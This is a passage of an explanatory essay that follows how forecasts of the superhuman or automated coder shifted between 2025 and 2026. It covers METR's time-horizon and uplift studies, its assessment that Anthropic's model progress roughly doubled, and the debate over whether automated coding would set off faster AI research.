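This defence supports the claim that a superhuman coder might arrive by 2027 better than it supports the median dates. Arrival by 2027 remains possible under a wide range of assumptions, but correcting two errors moved the medians by many months.

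### The longer forecast of December 2025

The model that replaced the original in December 2025 forecast a much later date for the superhuman coder. With every input at Lifland's median, the old time-horizon method gave January 2027 if the growth of time horizons accelerated and September 2028 if it did not. The new model gave December 2031. AI Futures Project described this as a shift of three to five years and attributed it more to better modelling than to new evidence.

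About two of the five years came from expecting less help from AI before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because of diminishing returns and the bug. Updated estimates, mostly of how horizons would grow, added about one year. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added another, and treating the computing power available for experiments as a limit on progress added one more.

The new model kept the accelerating horizon as its default, even though titotal had criticized that assumption most. Lifland's overall median for the automated coder (AC), the easier milestone that the team now used, was 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029.

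Kokotajlo had his own doubts about the METR trend. He didn't know whether an AC would need a horizon of one month or 100 years, and he pointed out that METR's method can lower an AI's measured horizon when the AI gets better at some tasks. He also worried that METR would have to stop measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost so much more to build and test. According to AI Futures Project, assuming a constant doubling time while keeping his other estimates delayed his forecast for the AC by five years, to 2034. If that doubling time was about four months, as it had been recently, the forecast was 2030.

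Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found an even wider spread. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he calculated that changing only the number that controls the acceleration could move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049. He considered time horizon too poorly defined to determine that number precisely.

Kwa's alternative model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It estimates the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as models improve but never reaches 100%. Humans do the rest, which limits the pace. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work, human researchers get through all the tasks 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, or twice as fast at 50% and 100 times as fast at 99%. Compute still limits how much this speeds up progress.

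Kwa guessed that AI was doing between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026. His model included neither an accelerating time horizon nor a separate gain from better research taste, and its median date for 99% automation was 2032. He concluded that any reasonable model would predict a superhuman AI researcher before 2036 unless progress stalled or people deliberately slowed it.

METR's note is a useful answer to titotal because it arrives at a date in the early 2030s without using the disputed curve. But Kwa spent only about 15 hours on it and called his inputs "educated guesses". He also thought it probably couldn't be tested on earlier years, when AI was automating very little research.

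### Earlier dates again in 2026

The forecasts soon moved back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the arrival of the automated coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030. METR had revised its test, and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the faster trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

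Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He based that change on his judgement of one model, whereas several measurements supported the shorter doubling time.

By August 2026, AI Futures Project no longer wanted to rely mainly on time horizon to estimate the date. The team acknowledged that it was unclear what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It added two other methods, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes software engineers. It gave uplift the most weight.

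In the simplest version of the uplift method, the extra speed from AI doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were already working twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every 5 months, and that an AC would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the AC in spring 2028.

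All three methods gave similar dates, and the forecasts moved slightly earlier. Kokotajlo said this made him somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledged that their existing views might have subconsciously biased them. Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his inputs for it. Halstead, who was forecasting for the first time, gave a 60% chance of an AC by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically possible, which the team had not made clear before.

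### How closely events have followed the story

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared their AI 2027 story with what had happened. They calculated in February that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the story's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, it moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

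Some predictions were much more accurate than others. AI 2027 predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, but the actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph on the website, which the team had used to promote its forecasting model, but at 1.04 times the pace of the model's simulations that matched the story.

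With more data, the authors raised their estimate to 75% in July and to between 70% and 90% in August. AI Futures Project said the AC would arrive in mid-2027 at 75%. The authors judged the story's section on mid-2026 less accurate, because China did not seem to have merged its AI projects or made acquiring compute a national priority.

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman objected that the overall score of 65% hid the most important result. AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development, and on that measure its authors had scored progress at only 17% of the predicted pace. Much of the overall score came from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

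Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was contributing to research at the start. They thought this contribution had grown about as fast as they predicted, but the 17% measured progress from the higher starting level they had originally assumed. Newman corrected his article. The lower starting level still counts against the original dates, because AI has further to go before it speeds up research as much as the story requires.

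## The dispute over whether automated coding is enough

A superhuman coder (SC) could arrive on schedule and still not start an intelligence explosion. Coding may be too small a part of AI research, or the rest of the work may need abilities that an AI doesn't gain by learning to code. For the first year and a half after AI 2027 came out, both sides of this dispute relied mostly on reasoning. In November 2026, METR published the first detailed outside estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at a leading company.

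### How much of the work is coding?

Steve Newman made the most direct objection in Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*. Engineers spend a lot of their time on things other than writing code, so an AI would need a much wider range of skills to take over even 80% of their work. Newman argued that automating that much still wouldn't come close to the fivefold speedup in AI research that *AI 2027* predicts from a superhuman coder, because progress also depends on compute and data.

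The arithmetic behind this objection is known as Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component helps a whole system. If a fraction *f* of the time goes to a step that becomes *s* times faster, and everything else stays the same, then:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f/s*)

Making coding 100 times faster would make research five times faster only if coding took up 81% of research time to begin with. That is hard to believe, because researchers also spend time waiting for training runs, discussing results and deciding what to try next.

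Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed for these bottlenecks, but they expect nearly effortless coding to change which experiments researchers run. If coding takes 40% of research time, making it instant makes research only 1.67 times as fast. But if teams also use the extra coding to design better experiments and avoid wasted runs, and so learn three times as much from the same compute, research becomes 5 times as fast.

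This answers the simple version of the objection, since Amdahl's law doesn't account for getting more out of the slow step. It is still only an argument, and the authors guessed how much more informative the experiments would become. Newman did a similar calculation for superintelligence, which AI 2027 gives a speedup of about 2,500 times. One way to reach that figure is to choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, stop bugs from wasting half of them, and use 25 times less compute on each. Newman thought any one of these would be a remarkable achievement.

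### Does skill at coding carry over?

Newman also doubted that AI good at code would become good at everything else so quickly. For example, AI had long surpassed the average radiologist at many kinds of image analysis, but it still couldn't do a radiologist's job. Lifland replied that large coding projects already require judgement, such as deciding on an approach and noticing when it isn't working. He expects those skills to transfer to less well-defined work. Kokotajlo and Lifland added that most barriers to AI doing all of AI research in 2027 would also stop it from becoming a superhuman coder by then.

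That makes a large gap between the two less likely but doesn't rule it out. Lifland's reply is a prediction about how AI generalises, and Newman lists it among the assumptions the forecast depends on.

Erdil and Barnett take the point about breadth further, arguing that AI research itself needs a broad set of abilities. They suspect that AI will take over much other work first. There is now some evidence that companies are trying to automate AI research first, as AI 2027 expected. Lifland and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic on how far it has automated its research tasks, and extending the trend would automate the whole job of research by late 2027. But a company's incentives only affect where it puts its effort, and they won't make research easier to automate if it does need broader abilities than most other jobs.

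Newman's other concern was that the AI would have too little practical experience. The self-driving car company Waymo rented a parking lot in San Francisco, where its idle cars kept honking at each other at night. Nobody on the development team seems to have foreseen this, and they found out only by running a lot of cars. AI 2027 leaves little time for such discoveries. In its scenario, AI has to become superhuman at biology without much help from biologists, and at business strategy without running many businesses.

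This objection applies mainly to the last part of the forecast, from automated research to superintelligence. Even if Newman is right, automated coding could still make AI research much faster. Erdil and Barnett's other objection, that a shortage of compute for experiments would limit that speedup, applies from the start and is easier to test.

### Why faster programmers are not enough evidence

One way to test the claim is to measure how much AI helps programmers. In February, METR (2026) reported on an experiment with 57 experienced open-source developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

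Ten of the developers had also taken part in METR's early 2025 study, which found that tasks took 19% longer with AI. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for those ten and 4% less for the newcomers, which means they worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. Both results are statistically compatible with no effect.

METR thinks the true effect was probably larger. Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so it was hard to tell how long a task had taken.

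Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect. They estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, taken literally, this would mean the AI helped Anthropic as much as if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. He thought this very unlikely.

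People may give high answers because they are thinking of speed rather than value. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users, the median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Someone who uses AI to finish ten minor jobs in an afternoon has worked fast, but might not have done most of them without it. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

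The amount of code engineers produce doesn't settle the dispute. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day as before by the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that such an increase would mean researchers were more than twice as productive overall if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

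None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving. The developers METR studied were working on open-source projects rather than AI research, and Anthropic's staff were estimating their own output.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November assessment examined progress in the AI models themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its AI for the work.

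METR had unusually good access, but it depended on Anthropic for the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests and that METR did not try the unreleased models itself. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

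The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading.

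METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not extend to messier real-world work. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

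Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is much clearer in the unreleased models. Anthropic's private estimate was similar to METR's. Brinsa reports that one of the company's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 in August, when Anthropic was publicly saying that the factor had not yet reached 2. This is some reassurance that METR read the data correctly, but both estimates came from inside the same company.

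### How much AI help a doubling requires

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued that doubling the pace of progress requires an enormous amount of help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
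2. Software research needs both labour and experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, output grows with the square root of labour when compute for experiments stays on its usual path. Software progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast therefore needs 4 to 9 times the labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After months of this, keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times the original amount.

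Cotra compares this to every Anthropic researcher living through ten days for each day outside. Ten times as many employees would achieve less, because large teams are harder to coordinate. She considers the figure very uncertain, but it is close to the 12-fold figure Anthropic's staff had informally reported by October. If AI progress keeps speeding up the research that produces it, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

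Cotra's calculation also helps with the dispute over compute. Erdil and Barnett may be right that a shortage of experiments wastes most of the extra labour. In her model, ten times the labour only doubles overall progress, but that is still a large increase, and it has apparently happened.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise concludes that METR's result rules out the strongest version of the compute objection, in which faster labour would hardly matter unless compute also grew faster. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, a version of the objection he had always found more plausible. METR's report made him much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence.

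### The authors' response

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Lifland and colleagues used it to derive a speedup of 1.7, which their own model had given a very low probability. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in multiplicative terms, the speedup is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. They calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

They then tried several ways of forecasting the superhuman AI researcher (SAR):

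| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in AI ability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in their model that match a speedup of 1.7 | February 2027 |

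The last method gives a later date if the simulations must also match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. Several of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation, so they may be too cautious. But the five methods are not independent evidence, since several start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself. The forecasters expect an SAR in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

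AI Futures Project has only preliminary ideas about why its model missed the speedup. It considered both wrong inputs and problems with the model's structure, and one of its leading explanations concerns AI that is almost an automated coder (AC). In December 2025, it had lowered its estimate of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated, and the METR result suggests that it overcorrected.

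### Other explanations for the speedup

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then changed his mind. In Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he points out that METR ruled out training compute as a major cause of the acceleration but did not rule out compute for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more compute. If Anthropic's compute for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast under a model by Greenblatt, even with no additional help from AI. This is a serious problem for Cotra's calculation, which assumes that compute for experiments stayed on trend.

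Tadepalli also thinks the uplift figures are implausible. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. The reports of a twelvefold uplift came from informal polls in which staff responded with emoji.

OpenAI asked its researchers a more concrete question, and the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the latest AI rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. This figure understates AI's total uplift because GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding model, and the comparison leaves out what older AI contributed. The figure is also for a different company.

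The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Epoch AI had found that the best score on its index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have gained the same one-time benefit from reasoning training later. This could also explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers, whose progress had already sped up.

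In its estimate, METR allows for causes other than AI in late 2025 but attributes the continuing acceleration mostly to AI. This directly answers nostalgebraist, though Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons. For now, the public evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up is much stronger than the evidence that AI caused most of the speedup.

### Is the superhuman coder still the starting point?

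If METR is right, AI sped up progress considerably before it had fully automated coding. That is consistent with AI 2027, where Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress two months before Agent-3 automates coding. Such an early speedup weakens Newman's objection that people would have to build the first superhuman coder without much help from AI.

The superhuman coder (SC) is less important as a starting point because much of the speedup came before it. Cotra estimates that AI has already made software progress 2 to 3 times as fast, about half the fivefold speedup that AI 2027 forecast from an SC, and Anthropic's engineers were still directing and reviewing the AI's code in mid-2026. The feedback loop seems to strengthen gradually as AI takes over more of the work, with no sudden change when it can do the last of the coding.

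The speedup also may not come from coding alone. In the simulations that match METR's result, AI typically has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. This is a model output, not a measurement, but if it is correct, AI has been learning to choose experiments while still learning to code. The 80% that METR attributes to AI includes every kind of help, so it is better evidence that AI can accelerate its own development than for the narrower claim that automated coding would be enough.
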